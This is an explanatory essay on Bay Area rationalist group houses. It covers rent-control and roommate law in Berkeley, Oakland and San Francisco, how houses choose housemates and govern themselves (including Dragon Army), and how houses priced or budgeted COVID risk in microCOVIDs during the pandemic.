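Separate leases would normally also spare residents from paying for one another's empty rooms. But they let the landlord choose each new tenant and reset the rent of a room as soon as its occupant leaves. One lease for the whole house lets the residents fill it with friends. Because these groups form to live with particular people, few rationalist houses seem likely to give that up for a rent ceiling.

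### Whether a city can cap unrelated housemates

Some American cities have tried to keep group houses out by limiting how many unrelated people may share a home. California's courts have blocked this since 1980. A Santa Barbara ordinance defined a family as any number of relatives or up to five unrelated people. Twelve unrelated people were living in a ten-bedroom house when the city told them they were breaking the rule. They admitted it but argued that the rule violated the right to privacy in the state constitution.

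The California Supreme Court decided *City of Santa Barbara v. Adamson* (1980) by four votes to three. The California Court of Appeal soon applied the same reasoning in *City of Chula Vista v. Pagard* to a city that allowed only three unrelated people to live together. It also struck down a permit requirement and extra rules on parking, spacing and inspections for several communal homes under one operator. The state's housing department still relied on both decisions in a December 2025 letter to the city of Moreno Valley (California HCD, 2025).

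A Berkeley house of eight unrelated rationalists is therefore as lawful as one with a family of eight. Cities can still enforce crowding limits that apply to everyone, and they can treat boarding houses differently from households. Under guidance from the City of Chula Vista, that distinction depends on whether the residents function as a single household. Residents who share meals, chores and a kitchen have a good claim to be one. Separate leases might weaken that claim but wouldn't defeat it, since HCD's summary of the Santa Barbara case describes an owner who was renting out rooms.

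Owners of rent-limited homes in Oakland may petition for a rent increase when the number of occupants grows, according to the City of Oakland's *Rent Adjustment Program (RAP)*. Tenants Together's *City of Oakland*, a summary of the city's tenant law, gives the increase as 5%. Each person usually still pays less after someone moves in. If four people paying $5,000 in total take in a fifth and the rent rises to $5,250, each person's share drops from $1,250 to $1,050.

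### Replacing housemates one at a time

In a rent-limited home, a group can keep an old rent by replacing its members gradually. Sam Anschell gave an example in 2026 from a building in San Francisco. Anschell and some friends had moved into a four-bedroom flat there in 2022, when such flats were listed at $6,500 a month. Four years later their rent had risen about 2%, to $6,630. Another group in the same building moved out of their four-bedroom flat together in 2025, and the landlord relisted it at $9,000. The difference is $28,440 a year, or $7,110 for each of four residents. Anschell argued that the second group could have handed their rooms to friends one by one, and those friends would have kept the saving "in perpetuity".

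The arithmetic is right, but the saving would have ended sooner. The City of San Francisco's *Rent Increases Under Section 6.14 And Costa-Hawkins* explains that once the last original occupant has left, San Francisco landlords who have given proper notice can raise the rent without limit on whoever remains. The friends of friends would have kept the old rent only while someone from the first group still lived there.

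Anschell also credited state law with holding down the rent, but the statewide limit can't have done that alone, because it allows increases of 5% a year plus inflation. Either the city's own limit was tighter or the landlord passed up some increases. An Oakland landlord who took every increase would have earned more. If four people had moved into a rent-limited Oakland flat in July 2022 at the same $6,500, increases of 2.5%, 2.3%, 0.8% and 2.3% each August from 2023 to 2026 would have brought the rent to about $7,030. Against a market rent of $9,000, each resident would be saving about $5,900 a year.

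When an approved housemate leaves a Berkeley rental, the landlord must generally let the remaining original tenants choose a replacement, according to the city Rent Board's *Subletting & Replacing Roommates*. The landlord may refuse only for a good reason, such as a bad rental history. If the landlord objects to a replacement, those tenants can petition for a lower rent. A landlord who forces them out by refusing replacements cannot charge the next group market rent. Oakland's rent board decided that tenants had no claim when an owner refused a replacement, but the city later added the right to replace a roommate to the services a landlord must provide.

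The landlord can reset the rent only when every original occupant has gone. In Berkeley an original occupant is generally someone who was a tenant or subtenant when the landlord last set a starting rent. If only one person signs the lease but the landlord has allowed a group to live there, everyone who moves in within 30 days counts. Residents of a new house therefore have good reason to fill its rooms in the first month, because any early arrival can protect the rent by staying. Someone who joins in the third year also pays the old rent, but the landlord can reset it once the original occupants have left.

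This gives the last founder power over the other housemates. Four newer residents may each keep a low rent only while the founder stays, and the founder may want to move in with a partner. Hiding the departure doesn't protect the others, because a landlord who accepts rent without knowing about it can still reset the rent. A landlord who has written notice of the departure and keeps accepting the old rent from them may lose that right. The landlord can also agree in writing to delay the increase for up to six months, which gives the household time to decide whether to stay.

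Oakland uses a similar test of whether original occupants remain, but landlords have tried to narrow who counts as one. The Oaklandside's *Can landlords raise the rent when roommates move out in Oakland?* describes a lawsuit by Lily Woo, who rented a two-bedroom Oakland flat with a partner in 2024 for $2,350 a month. According to the suit, the property manager had only the partner sign the lease, while Woo signed a statement that Woo was not an original tenant. The partner left the next year, Woo brought in a new roommate, and the landlord raised the rent by 27%, or about $635 a month. Berkeley's 30-day rule appears to prevent this tactic. In Oakland, each member of a new house would do well to get on the lease.

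A Berkeley or Oakland group could thus copy Anschell's flat by renting a flat in an older multi-unit building and keeping at least one original occupant. This would not work in an exempt detached house on a single lease, where the landlord can raise the rent whether or not anyone leaves. If the statewide limit applies to the house, the landlord can currently raise the rent by up to 8.8%, and can set a new rent without that limit whenever the house empties.

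Even where the method works, the savings depend on how much market rents have risen since the group moved in. For four-bedroom homes in Berkeley whose tenancies began between 2011 and 2015, Williams and Eberhart give a median rent limit of $3,645, compared with $5,678 for new tenancies in 2025. Four residents of such a home save about $6,100 a year each, close to Anschell's figure. But for tenancies that began between 2021 and 2024, the median limit is $5,304 and the saving is only about $1,120 a year each, so a Berkeley house from Anschell's year would have lost little by breaking up.

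### Master tenants and empty rooms

Many shared homes have a master tenant, a resident who holds the lease, collects rent from the others, and takes on most of the risk. The arrangement suits landlords, who get one payment and have one person to call, and newcomers, who can join without signing anything with the landlord as long as the lease allows subletting.

That risk comes mainly from unpaid rent. If a subtenant doesn't pay, the master tenant still owes the landlord the full amount, and a shortfall can get the whole household evicted. Since Measure BB, a Berkeley landlord can evict for unpaid rent only when the debt reaches one month of the federal government's estimate of fair rent for a home of that size. If that estimate were around $5,500 for a five-bedroom house and one housemate stopped paying their $1,100 a month, the debt would take five months to reach the threshold, though the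 household would still owe the money.

The master tenant can't charge extra for carrying the risk. Berkeley limits a subtenant's share of the rent roughly in proportion to the space they occupy, and the statewide act bars a master tenant from collecting more in total than the landlord charges. A large bedroom can cost more than a small one, but the master tenant can't live free by having the others cover the whole rent. After 14 days in a Berkeley home, a subtenant has the same protection against eviction as other tenants, and a master tenant can remove them only for a legal reason and through a formal court process. If the housemate is a replacement roommate rather than a subtenant, only the landlord can evict, and the eviction covers the entire household.

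When a room is empty, the remaining residents immediately have to cover its rent. In the $5,500 house, one vacancy raises the other four residents' shares from $1,100 to $1,375, and a second raises them to about $1,833, close to the price of a studio. A vacancy has a larger effect in the three-bedroom house at $3,100, where it raises the other two residents' shares from about $1,033 to $1,550. Large houses lose people more often, but each departure raises the others' rent by less. This may be the best financial argument for large houses, since their rooms are no cheaper.

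It is often unclear who has to find the next housemate until somebody leaves. A commenter on Jen Baik's guide to starting group houses urged founders to settle this in a written contract, ideally notarised, that states who pays the landlord, what the subletting rules are, and who finds a successor for each bedroom. The commenter was most concerned about the period after the first fixed lease ends, when founders can usually leave at short notice. Unless they have agreed to find their own replacements, whoever stays longest may end up keeping the house solvent alone. The warning seems to come from experience, though the commenter didn't describe a particular house.

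Leaving the founder to cover the rent on empty rooms fits badly with the rent rules. In a rent-limited home, the founder who stays longest keeps everyone's rent low and is also the person most likely to have to cover those rooms. A fair contract would presumably make the other residents share that cost, since they benefit most from the founder's staying.

Berkeley's rationalist houses have an advantage in filling rooms because they share a pool of applicants. Managers can post a vacancy on a Facebook housing board for East Bay effective altruists and rationalists, or take names from the volunteer's form. They can also fill gaps with visitors, who often want a room for only a few weeks. Fewer people want to join a house with unusual expectations, and its residents can calculate exactly how much each month of waiting for the right person costs.

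### Renting against owning

Because rents are high and landlords have wide freedom to raise them, members of the community have sometimes asked why friends don't buy a house together. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter guessed that half of all rationalist group houses fell apart through conflict, and argued that this favoured renting. Tenants who fall out can move out separately, while joint owners face something like a divorce with more than two parties.

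Another participant strongly disagreed with the guess, and could think of only one public story of a group house ending badly. The same person knew of plenty that had closed amicably because young single people in the Bay Area "live ever-changing lives". When there was conflict, often one resident moved out and the house stayed open. This reply is more convincing, because the first commenter had admitted that the 50% came from remembered stories and that quiet houses make poor stories.

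Both nevertheless preferred renting. The second commenter's reason, that residents change too often for shared ownership to be practical, holds even for houses where people get along. If five people own a house equally and one leaves, the other four must each buy another 5% of it. On a $1 million house that is $50,000 each, and they may have to fund another buyout the following year if someone else moves away. A departing tenant gives notice and helps look for a replacement.

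A third participant suggested ways to pay for buyouts. Each owner could promise in advance to buy a minimum fraction of a departing member's share, with an exemption for people short of cash. The house could also keep a common investment fund, or take out a collective loan and repay it when a new member bought in. The participant conceded that a house should expect to manage only one buyout at a time, and wasn't sure how anyone would enforce the promises. The first commenter allowed an exception for people who had already lived together happily for a year, but only with a contract covering what happened when someone left, including what to do if house prices had changed.

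The simplest proposal was for one rich person to buy the house and rent rooms to everyone else. This avoids buyouts and lets residents come and go, but it makes a friend the landlord, and in Berkeley the others may have fewer rights than they would with a stranger. A tenant who shares a kitchen or bathroom with a landlord who was living there first has no rent limit under the city's ordinance and no protection against eviction without cause. In Oakland, the Owens ruling limits the rent of housemates in that position, because Owens was a landlord renting out bedrooms in the house where he lived.

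## Choosing housemates and making house rules

A few months with the wrong housemate can be miserable, even in a rental, where people can part without selling anything. Founders try to prevent this by choosing housemates carefully and agreeing on how to live together. The fullest accounts come from two Berkeley houses, Zendo and Dragon Army, and from residents who compared experiences on LessWrong.

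### What the house is for

Shannon Friedman counted almost any preference as part of a house's founding vision, from the residents' life goals to keeping the sink free of dishes. Her housemates at Zendo agreed to a cleaner, a hot tub and a "paleo 2.0" kitchen, stocked for a diet loosely based on what people ate before farming. She wanted everyone to accept each goal explicitly so that nobody would be silently dissatisfied. According to one comment under *Tips for Starting Group Houses*, adults who feel free to say what they want can usually reach a compromise, and a group that can't agree at all shouldn't live together.

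Duncan Sabien, who then worked at CFAR, asked much more of his housemates because he thought existing rationalist houses did too little to help residents improve themselves or finish large projects together. His house, Dragon Army, was named after a squad in the science fiction novel *Ender's Game* and ran in Berkeley for six months from autumn 2017. Sabien was its "commander", and residents were meant to spend about 20 hours a week on house activities. In *Dragon Army Retrospective* (2018), he graded the house B-minus against an ordinary rationalist house and D-minus against his original plan.

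Most founders find that people don't want to commit to a house before knowing that others will. Sabien's draft charter addressed this with a conditional promise. Each person would agree to move to within five miles of downtown Berkeley that summer, but only if at least seven others signed the same promise.

### Choosing members

The Bailey began with Katja Grace's invitation list, followed by what she called "algorithmic and experimental shenanigans". She didn't explain the phrase, but it suggests that the first residents were not simply the people at the top of her list.

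A founder who fills a house from an invitation list chooses people they already know and like. Those people may not like one another, and anyone new to the area is left out. *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, an account of a community centre in the city, describes how newcomers were kept at the edge of the scene because much of the socialising happened in group houses, where residents invited people they already knew and trusted.

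In 2017, Grace and Scott Alexander invited a somewhat wider group to apply by advertising the Ward Street houses to readers of their blogs. People could apply with a group of friends or ask Grace to match them with others. Alexander warned that some people found the local community disappointing and hard to get into. He thought the new houses might help but made no promises.

Sabien planned to interview each applicant to Dragon Army individually. He wanted people who hoped to do some good in the world, would fit in with the others, and had steady enough finances to stay. About 20 people also spent a trial weekend together, and about ten of them later formed the house. This method favors people with enthusiasm and spare time. It excludes people with precarious incomes and probably most people with small children or very long working hours.

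It also let in several people who didn't want what Sabien was offering. A weekend can show whether people enjoy one another's company, but not who will still come to a house meeting in the fourth month. Sabien later wished he had started weekly duties during the roughly six weeks the group spent looking for a house, because he thought the less committed members would have dropped out before moving in.

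Some residents prefer a much longer test. A commenter on *Group house norms really do seem toxic to many people*, a warning by someone who had lived in an Oakland group house for about a year, described a two-month probation without naming the house or its city. At the end, everyone in the commenter's house scored the newcomer, who could stay only if the score was high enough. In the San Francisco houses that Ruiz and You describe, the trial is a sublet of up to a few months.

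Two months is long enough for housemates to learn whether someone washes up, and a score can record lukewarm feelings that a yes-or-no vote would hide. But the result can depend on how the house combines the scores, which the commenter didn't explain. If newcomers need an average of 7.5 out of 10, someone who gets four nines and a two averages 7.6 and stays, even though one resident strongly dislikes them. Someone who gets five sevens has to leave, even though nobody dislikes them. A house that cares more about avoiding conflict than about finding exciting housemates could instead require a minimum score from every resident.

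Probation excludes people who can't risk moving twice in a few months. In Berkeley, it also depends on rejected newcomers leaving voluntarily, because they are already protected against eviction when the house votes after two months.

Housing boards and forms reach people who don't get invitations. *How to Get Housing in Berkeley*, written by a volunteer in 2022, urged readers not to hesitate before asking about rooms. By 2025 the same volunteer was also running the referral form, through which house managers contact applicants if they have a room free on the right dates. On the undated form *Bay Area Rationalist Housing*, people gave their names, dates, preferred area, approximate rent and the number of people moving, and everyone who filled it in could see the answers. This saved both sides time, but someone trying to get away from a difficult housemate might not have wanted to announce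 the move there.

These forms mainly match dates and budgets, so residents still have to find out what an applicant is like. *berkeley group house spots open*, a post by effective altruists, collected interest through a one-minute form. Panickssery, who advertised a six-bedroom house in 2023 with a similar form, expected summer interns to pass through and short-term visitors from June. Short stays limit the harm of a bad match, but the house has to find new people more often.

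Haight St. Commons, a network of more than two dozen communities in San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland, uses one application form for all its houses. The network is not specifically rationalist. Applicants fill out the form only once, but the residents of each house still choose their own housemates. Someone who is unpopular at one house could presumably get a poor reputation at the others.

Parents can have trouble under any of these methods. *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe*, a proposal for a rationalist housing development with separate homes, describes friends who would like to live near a family but not share a house with a small child. The proposal also called for prices to suit everyone from a poor programming student to a Google engineer. A house with equal rooms and equal rents can't offer that range, so it excludes some people by income before the housemates meet them.

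### Who has the final say

Friedman wanted Zendo to make its main decisions by consensus. This takes longer than a majority vote and lets one person block a plan, but nobody has to live under a rule they opposed or with housemates who outvoted them.

Dragon Army had both house votes and a commander, Sabien. Under the draft charter, a new house custom needed more than 60% of residents in favour, fewer than 20% against, and no "hard veto". In a house of eleven (Sabien and the ten people he later graded), that meant at least seven supporters and at most two opponents. Any resident could use a veto, so the process was closer to consensus than the military name suggests. If a week passed without a new proposal, Sabien would offer three. The residents could pick one or propose three others for him to choose from. He also broke deadlocks and decided who joined.

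But the commander had little real power. A critic commenting on *Dragon Army Retrospective* contrasted him with a drill instructor, who can end a recruit's career by throwing the recruit out. Sabien's housemates paid rent, and the critic assumed most had signed the lease, so anyone who refused to do push-ups could stay as an ordinary housemate. A resident replied that this was roughly correct. Not everyone was on the lease or paid a significant share of the rent, but anyone who did both would have been very hard to remove, even if everyone else wanted them gone. The resident did think the others would have deferred to Sabien over an expulsion. The critic suggested that only free rent would give a commander real authority, but conceded that this would be exorbitantly expensive.

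Sabien himself complained that he had given too few orders. About half the residents had hoped for more structure, but he held back to avoid upsetting the other half. The critic's account explains his restraint better than a lack of nerve does. If Sabien had given an order and several people had ignored it, everyone would have seen how little he could do about it.

He described the underlying difficulty as a stag hunt, a standard puzzle in game theory. In his version, ten hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting rabbits. Each hunter uses 5 points to hunt the stag, and if they catch it they share 100, so each gains 5 overall. A hunter who chooses rabbits uses 1 point and gets 3, a gain of 2. If even one hunter chooses rabbits, the stag escapes and the other nine each lose 5 points.

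For a hunter who can count on the 2 points from rabbits, the stag is the better choice only if there is at least a 70% chance that all nine others will join in. If they decide independently, each must be about 96% likely to join. Few people keep household promises that reliably, which helps explain why residents of an ambitious house might sensibly hold back.

A commenter doubted that housework fits this picture, because one person who cleans the bathroom sink still leaves it a bit cleaner for everyone, and the others do best by letting that person carry on. A Dragon Army resident answered with the example of a house event, where someone who cancels another engagement to be there on time has wasted the effort if the rest arrive late. Both examples are sound, but they call for different rules. Residents need to be confident that others will come to a shared event, while for the sink they need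 a way to deal with people who are happy to let others clean.

### Chores, food and meetings

Dragon Army's residents came to share housework through "effort exchange". Two people helped a third for about half an hour, then the three rotated until each had been helped. Residents often used the time for chores. Sabien liked this more than any other custom they tried, and wished he had added a half-hour cleaning session for everyone three times a week.

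Some of the San Francisco houses that Ruiz and You describe use chore points and leaderboards instead. The most elaborate version comes from a nine-bedroom house in Los Angeles that is not described as rationalist. *Cybernetic Governance in a Coliving House* (2025) reports on 18 months of running the house without managers. Each resident owes 100 points a month and earns them by claiming chores. A chore gains points steadily until someone does it. If cleaning the oven gained two points a day, it would be worth 40 after 20 days, or two-fifths of a resident's monthly duty, and somebody would eventually choose to do it for the points.

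The house was 98% occupied during the experiment, but its rents were below market, which would keep rooms full under almost any chore system. Still, raising the reward for a chore until someone claims it has an advantage over a rota, because residents don't have to agree in advance on how unpleasant each job is. Whoever minds cleaning the oven least will probably claim that job first.

Food can be shared or private. The Bailey's residents bought MealSquares, a packaged meal, in bulk and sometimes cooked elaborate dinners. Sabien's charter proposed that anyone could eat any food in the house unless its owner had made an exception, and that exceptions should be rare. This is convenient for rice and oil, but it also means a housemate may eat the main ingredient of someone's planned dinner. Private food causes problems too. Someone who spent a month at Decision Tree, an eight-bedroom house in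 north Oakland, recalled that the worst discussion there was about an item in the fridge that nobody would claim. The residents eventually assumed it had belonged to someone who had moved out.

On Tuesdays, one to three Dragon Army residents bought food with house money and cooked for everybody. The rest of the evening ranged from discussing household business to talking in pairs. Sabien later thought each dinner should have ended with the same half-hour review of the week. For the first six weeks, the residents also exercised together three times a week, and they missed sessions only when they were ill or travelling. They stopped because the hours were hard on some people and the exercise didn't suit about half the house. Sabien regretted this because the sessions had been one of the few fixed times when everybody met.

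Later some residents gradually began to spend more of their time in their rooms, at work or with old friends. One, who worked all day at a desktop computer in a bedroom, thought the layout was partly to blame. In this resident's view, smaller or shared bedrooms and a common office would have brought people together without anyone having to call a meeting.

Few houses have published rules on noise or guests. The former Oakland resident who warned about group houses said common causes of conflict included noise, showers, belongings left in common rooms and how much clothing people wore there. These subjects are awkward to raise with a stranger at an interview, which may be why residents often discover their differences after moving in.

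### Paying for shared things

Grace didn't explain how The Bailey's internal currency worked. Sabien also wanted an internal economy at Dragon Army, in which residents could exchange money and effort. This lets a busy person pay a housemate to do the vacuuming, and both may be happy with the trade. It works badly for penalties, because a well-paid resident could be late every week and pay someone else to do the push-ups required as punishment.

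Zendo's residents paid for their hot tub in ordinary dollars. Before asking them to agree, Friedman listed every expected cost, including paying the housekeeper to look after the tub, and added a margin because she had heard that projects usually run about 20% over budget. The cost still exceeded her estimate, so she checked that the others would accept an increase. They then gave her a spending limit, which let her finish the job without consulting them about every purchase.

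Friedman gave no prices, so the figures in this example are invented. Five residents plan a $3,000 tub, and the 20% margin brings the estimate to $3,600, or $720 each. The cost then rises to $4,500, or $900 each. If every resident is willing to pay up to $1,000, the organiser can spend up to $5,000 and go ahead. But if one resident will pay no more than $200, they can't split the cost equally. With voluntary contributions, the other four can still have the tub for $1,075 each.

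The drawback is that residents have a reason to offer less than the tub is worth to them if they expect others to pay anyway. This may not matter much in a small group of friends, because people notice who never contributes, but it would matter more in a large house where residents come and go.

At Dragon Army, everyone was to pay an extra 10% of their rent into a common fund, or $110 a month on a typical $1,100 room. The fund wasn't enough, and a few generous residents kept covering the difference. Sabien thought 25%, or $275, would have been better. A larger fund spares people many small requests for money, but it makes the house more expensive for those who can least afford it.

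### When agreement breaks down

A reader of Friedman's advice pointed out that housemates who agree on aims still need a way to settle disputes, because somebody will eventually fail to do what they promised or turn out to have understood it differently. Friedman replied that she tried to automate as much as possible, mainly by hiring the housekeeper. This works for chores, because residents no longer have to check on one another, but it doesn't settle disagreements about personal habits, such as how late a housemate stays up.

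At Dragon Army, a resident who had let the others down did push-ups or paid $5, and everyone was then supposed to consider the matter closed. This suited small lapses, but Sabien found it far too weak for serious ones, and the next step up seemed to be expulsion. He had also never checked whether residents were putting in their 20 hours. Late in the experiment, a resident asked whether the house actually had standards, and Sabien admitted that it didn't.

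A former fraternity member who replied to the Oakland warning made the best case for standing rules. The fraternity had the same quarrels over noise, money and cleaning, with a few altercations every semester. The head of its standards board took complaints, anonymously if necessary, and asked uninvolved members to find a solution. They might order mediation, extra chores or a fine. Everyone had to attend a weekly house meeting unless they had a good excuse, and an outside adviser sometimes mediated. If someone's behaviour remained intolerable, the members voted anonymously on whether that person should leave and by what date.

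The commenter admitted that this would be hard to scale down to eight people. In a house that small, residents will usually soon work out who made an anonymous complaint about the shower, and most of them will be friends or partners of somebody in the dispute. A vote to expel a tenant also has no legal force. Weekly meetings and an outside mediator would be much easier to copy, and the mediator could be someone trusted from another house.

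Other residents put more weight on choosing the right people. A commenter who had lived in several rationalist houses in the Bay Area and New York, most of them happily, recommended looking for housemates with similar standards of cleanliness, maturity and lifestyle. The commenter thought it was then fine to live with people one only vaguely liked, although a single bad housemate could ruin everything. A stricter rule of thumb from boarding school, mentioned in the same discussion, was that living with people one finds merely okay is terrible. A questionnaire about habits suits the commenter's approach, while Grace's list fits the stricter rule better.

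The evidence for choosing compatible housemates is somewhat stronger than the evidence for house rules, if only because one person could compare several houses. But choosing well doesn't make rules unnecessary. Sabien chose his housemates with unusual care and still found that they had different ideas of what they had promised. Compatibility among current housemates also doesn't guarantee that new ones will fit in.

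Both approaches are harder in larger houses. Five residents form ten pairs who have to get along, and eight form 28. The former Oakland resident warned that big houses easily split into coalitions that want different things, and that residents who like the culture have to keep defending it as people move in and out. Residents who are short of money may also accept the first applicant who can pay for an empty room. A few such decisions can give a quiet house a noisy majority without a vote to change the rules.

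Small houses can have coalitions too. One commenter recalled three-person student flats in which two friends routinely blamed the third for any problem, usually without the third knowing. This kept the peace between the two friends, though the commenter admitted it was nasty.

### Leaving

A commenter on the Oakland warning advised people to decide before moving in how bad things would have to get for them to leave. The commenter also suggested that residents keep a record of good and bad experiences for their own use, because memory is unreliable after an argument, but warned against using it as evidence against housemates.

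Dragon Army's draft charter made anyone who left responsible for their share of the rent, bills and house fund until they found a replacement. This obligation would also end once they had presented three viable candidates, even if the house rejected all of them, so that the remaining housemates couldn't keep turning people down. The rule was fair to the people who stayed, but hard on someone leaving after a quarrel, who would have to recommend the house to three strangers while paying rent in two places.

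Sabien had made it hard to leave so that everyone would take the six months seriously. He came to regret this, and wished he had arranged for another local house, such as Event Horizon, to take people who were unhappy after three or four months. A resident agreed that some people would have chosen to leave this way. The arrangement would also have made it safer to ask whether a person's presence was good for both sides, which is hard to discuss when that person has nowhere else to live.

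## Pricing infection risk during the pandemic

When COVID-19 reached the Bay Area in early 2020, moving out of an unhappy house became much harder. Residents had to hire a van or let strangers carry their furniture, and they would spend nearly all day in their next home. Housemates also had far more to disagree about, because someone who caught the virus on a date could bring it home to a shared kitchen. The microCOVID Project's *Using the Risk Tracker with your household/pod*, a guide for people living together, puts the chance of infecting each housemate at 30%. At that rate, one infection in a house of ten could be expected to cause nearly three more.

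When one resident went on a date, nine others shared the infection risk. Economists call this kind of effect on other people an externality. A house could settle whether to hire a cleaner with a single vote, but residents now had to judge every haircut and visit, and some feared the virus far more than others. The LessWrong writer mingyuan, who lived in a Berkeley group house, compared the situation to marriage. People had picked housemates who were pleasant and paid the rent, and suddenly had to trust them with life-and-death decisions. In a bubble of 12 people who mixed freely only with one another, even a small decision took an hour of discussion.

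### The microCOVID method

The best-known attempt to replace these discussions with a number came from Ibasho, a communal house in San Francisco whose residents leaned towards rationalist thinking. They locked down in March 2020 and spent the next four months negotiating, according to Benjamin Shaya, a software engineer in their bubble (IEEE Spectrum, *These Technologists Are Trying to Make COVID-19 Risk Assessment More of a Science*). They wrote rules, and then everyone asked for exceptions; one person wanted to see a dentist, and another, who was single, wanted to go on a date. Other houses copied the rules, and Shaya came across them again when looking into joining a group house.

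Catherine Olsson, an AI safety researcher at Ibasho, proposed giving each resident a limited amount of risk to spend. The unit was the microCOVID, a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID-19. To estimate the risk of an activity, the microCOVID Project's *Computing microCOVIDs* multiplies two numbers:

Cost in microCOVIDs = activity risk × person risk

The activity risk is the chance of catching the virus if the other person has it. The person risk is the chance that they do have it, in millionths, based on local case numbers and their recent behaviour. If watching a film indoors with a friend carries an 8% activity risk and the friend has a 1% chance of being infected, or 10,000 in a million, the risk for the evening is 8% × 10,000, or 800 microCOVIDs. The project estimated that a well-fitted N95 mask cut the wearer's risk to about an eighth, so a resident who wore one could go out more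 often for the same total risk.

Small risks can be added together. The microCOVID Project's *We measure the riskiness of interactions in "microCOVIDs"* gives an example with invented numbers, in which two grocery trips at 25 microCOVIDs each and two masked outdoor walks with friends at 1 each add up to 52 for the week. Adding probabilities overstates the combined risk, but the error is trivial at this scale.

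Ibasho's residents agreed to keep each person's risk of infection below 1% a year, or 10,000 microCOVIDs. The microCOVID Project's *Q&A* explains that they chose this figure partly by comparing it with driving. About 12% of infected people still had symptoms after four months, so a 1% chance of infection meant roughly a 0.12% chance of lasting illness. An average American's yearly driving carried almost the same chance of an injury that left some permanent impairment. The limit was probably more cautious than this comparison suggests, because the driving figure counts people still impaired after five years, while many people with symptoms at four months would presumably recover. The residents also considered other people, and reckoned that hospitals would cope if everyone who could stay at home kept to a similar limit.

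A resident can't spend all 10,000 on outings, because some of the risk comes from housemates. Suppose each of *N* residents takes on *B* microCOVIDs outside the house. Each person's total is then their own *B* plus 30% of *B* from each of the other *N* − 1 residents. Setting that total equal to the yearly limit *R* gives the project's formula:

*B* = *R* / (1 + 0.3 × (*N* − 1))

Dividing by 52 gives a weekly risk budget. The table shows the results for a 1% yearly limit, with fractions dropped.

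| Residents | Outside budget per person, yearly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 192 |
| 3 | 6,250 | 120 |
| 5 | 4,545 | 87 |
| 7 | 3,571 | 68 |
| 9 | 2,941 | 56 |

The white paper lists nine residents at Ibasho, with 2,400 microCOVIDs each a year, while catherio (2020), in *microCOVID.org*, the post that announced the calculator, gives 3,000, or about 58 a week. For a nine-person house, the higher figure follows from a 30% chance of infecting a housemate, and the lower one from 40%, which the project used elsewhere. The week of two grocery trips and two walks would have used almost all of the higher allowance. catherio also knew of a house with an allowance of 4 microCOVIDs a week, enough for four masked walks and no shopping.

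The microCOVID Project's *Introduction* warned readers that the tool's creators were not experts on the virus, though one was a primary-care doctor, and that nobody had peer-reviewed the work.

The fullest account of the budget in use comes from a seven-person house. Before August 2020, its residents could meet friends outdoors, masked and at a distance, but anything else needed the group's agreement. One resident wanted to see a partner and another wanted to see a bodyworker, and each had to decide whether the other's happiness was worth the risk. The house then gave everyone 68 microCOVIDs a week to use without asking. According to the microCOVID Project's *microCOVID Risk Tracker*, stress between housemates over COVID fell dramatically, and they hardly needed meetings about it any more. This account calls for some caution because its writer had spent months improving the tracker that the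 post launched. The house was probably the Hearth, an Oakland co-op whose seven residents, according to The Bold Italic, included Jeremy Blanchard, who worked on the tracker. Neither source describes the house as rationalist.

### A dollar per microCOVID

For six to nine months, Event Horizon, a rationalist group house in Berkeley, charged residents $1 for each microCOVID they took on. A microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID, so the rule priced an infection at $1 million. A hypothetical week of shopping and walks would have cost a resident $52. Coffee indoors with a friend would have cost about $60, based on the white paper's estimate of about 60 microCOVIDs when one person in a thousand has the virus.

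A LessWrong commenter thought this was far too much and roughly estimated what an infection would cost the house. The commenter assumed that the house had 15 residents with an average age of about 30, and that if one got infected, about 10 would in total.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 infections × 0.02% fatality × $10 million per life | $20,000 |
| Lost work | 10 people × 80 hours × $20 | $16,000 |
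| Lost well-being | 10 people × 336 hours × $10 | $33,600 |
| Isolation | 15 people × $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | | $84,600 |

By these figures, a microCOVID should have cost about 8.5 cents, less than a tenth of what residents paid. The commenter acknowledged leaving out long COVID, which could raise the total a lot, but doubted that 15 people would together pay that much to prevent one infection.

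A former resident replied that they would have, and would have thought it cheap. This resident remembered about eight people living in the house, and an assumption that one infection would lead to two or three more. Fewer infections should have lowered the price, but the residents feared long COVID and valued their time highly, including the good their work did for others. One participant in the discussion, who worked on LessWrong, would not have given up two weeks of that work for $8,000 and thought $30,000 to $40,000 might be about right. The critic found this puzzling, because $15,000 would pay a good software engineer for a month. Another participant answered that money couldn't supply the judgement and contacts an engineer would need to work alone.

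Someone else reconstructed the $1 more directly. They valued their life at $50 million, counted long COVID as being as bad as the risk of death, and arrived at about $200,000 per person, or $1 million for five people. But with the critic's fatality rate, these values give only $20,000 per person ($50 million × 0.02% × 2). Reaching $200,000 requires a rate of 0.2%, the top of the white paper's range of 0.1% to 0.2% for people under 40. Most of the gap between 8.5 cents and a dollar thus came from three numbers that nobody knew well: the fatality rate, the harm from long COVID, and the value of a life.

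The one-dollar charge still looks somewhat high by the residents' own reckoning. Such a charge is meant to make people pay for harm to others, since they already have reason to protect themselves. If an infection spread to two or three housemates and cost each of them $200,000, the charge should have been 40 to 60 cents.

A resident of another rationalist house, which had 15 people and an unstated location, defended a high price. Residents there had made their own calculation in about June 2020, using a fatality rate of 0.1% and multiplying by five for long COVID. With those two changes, the critic's total rises to about $565,000. The resident also pointed out that people would not pay a hundred times as much to avoid a certain infection as to avoid a 1% chance of one, because each extra dollar is harder to give up. So a person could sensibly pay $25 for a grocery trip without having $1 million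 to spend on avoiding the disease.

The critic also objected that young people drink, drive and eat badly without paying anything like this to avoid the risks, so perhaps they exaggerate the value of their lives when someone asks them to calculate it. This is a fair worry about any price that people calculate for themselves. Readers of the calculator's launch post also had trouble setting a price. A 25-year-old reader put a microCOVID at one cent, or $10,000 per infection, and another replied that anyone who believed this should stop trying to avoid the virus. The first reader later divided $10,000 of yearly spending money by a budget of 10,000 microCOVIDs and got $1, a hundred times the earlier figure.

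The resident who proposed Event Horizon's rule thought it helped mainly by getting people to put numbers on costs and benefits. Once they had done the arithmetic, it was very hard to justify a price high enough to match how carefully they were already living. At $1 per microCOVID, refusing a masked walk that carried one microCOVID of risk made sense only if the walk was worth less than a dollar. The price had therefore probably made the house less cautious, even though the critic attacked it as extravagant.

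### Budgets and prices compared

Few houses charged money for infection risk. One participant guessed that 10% to 20% of group houses had done so, but another knew of only one to three, and the two could name three between them. Risk budgets were more common, perhaps because the calculator included one.

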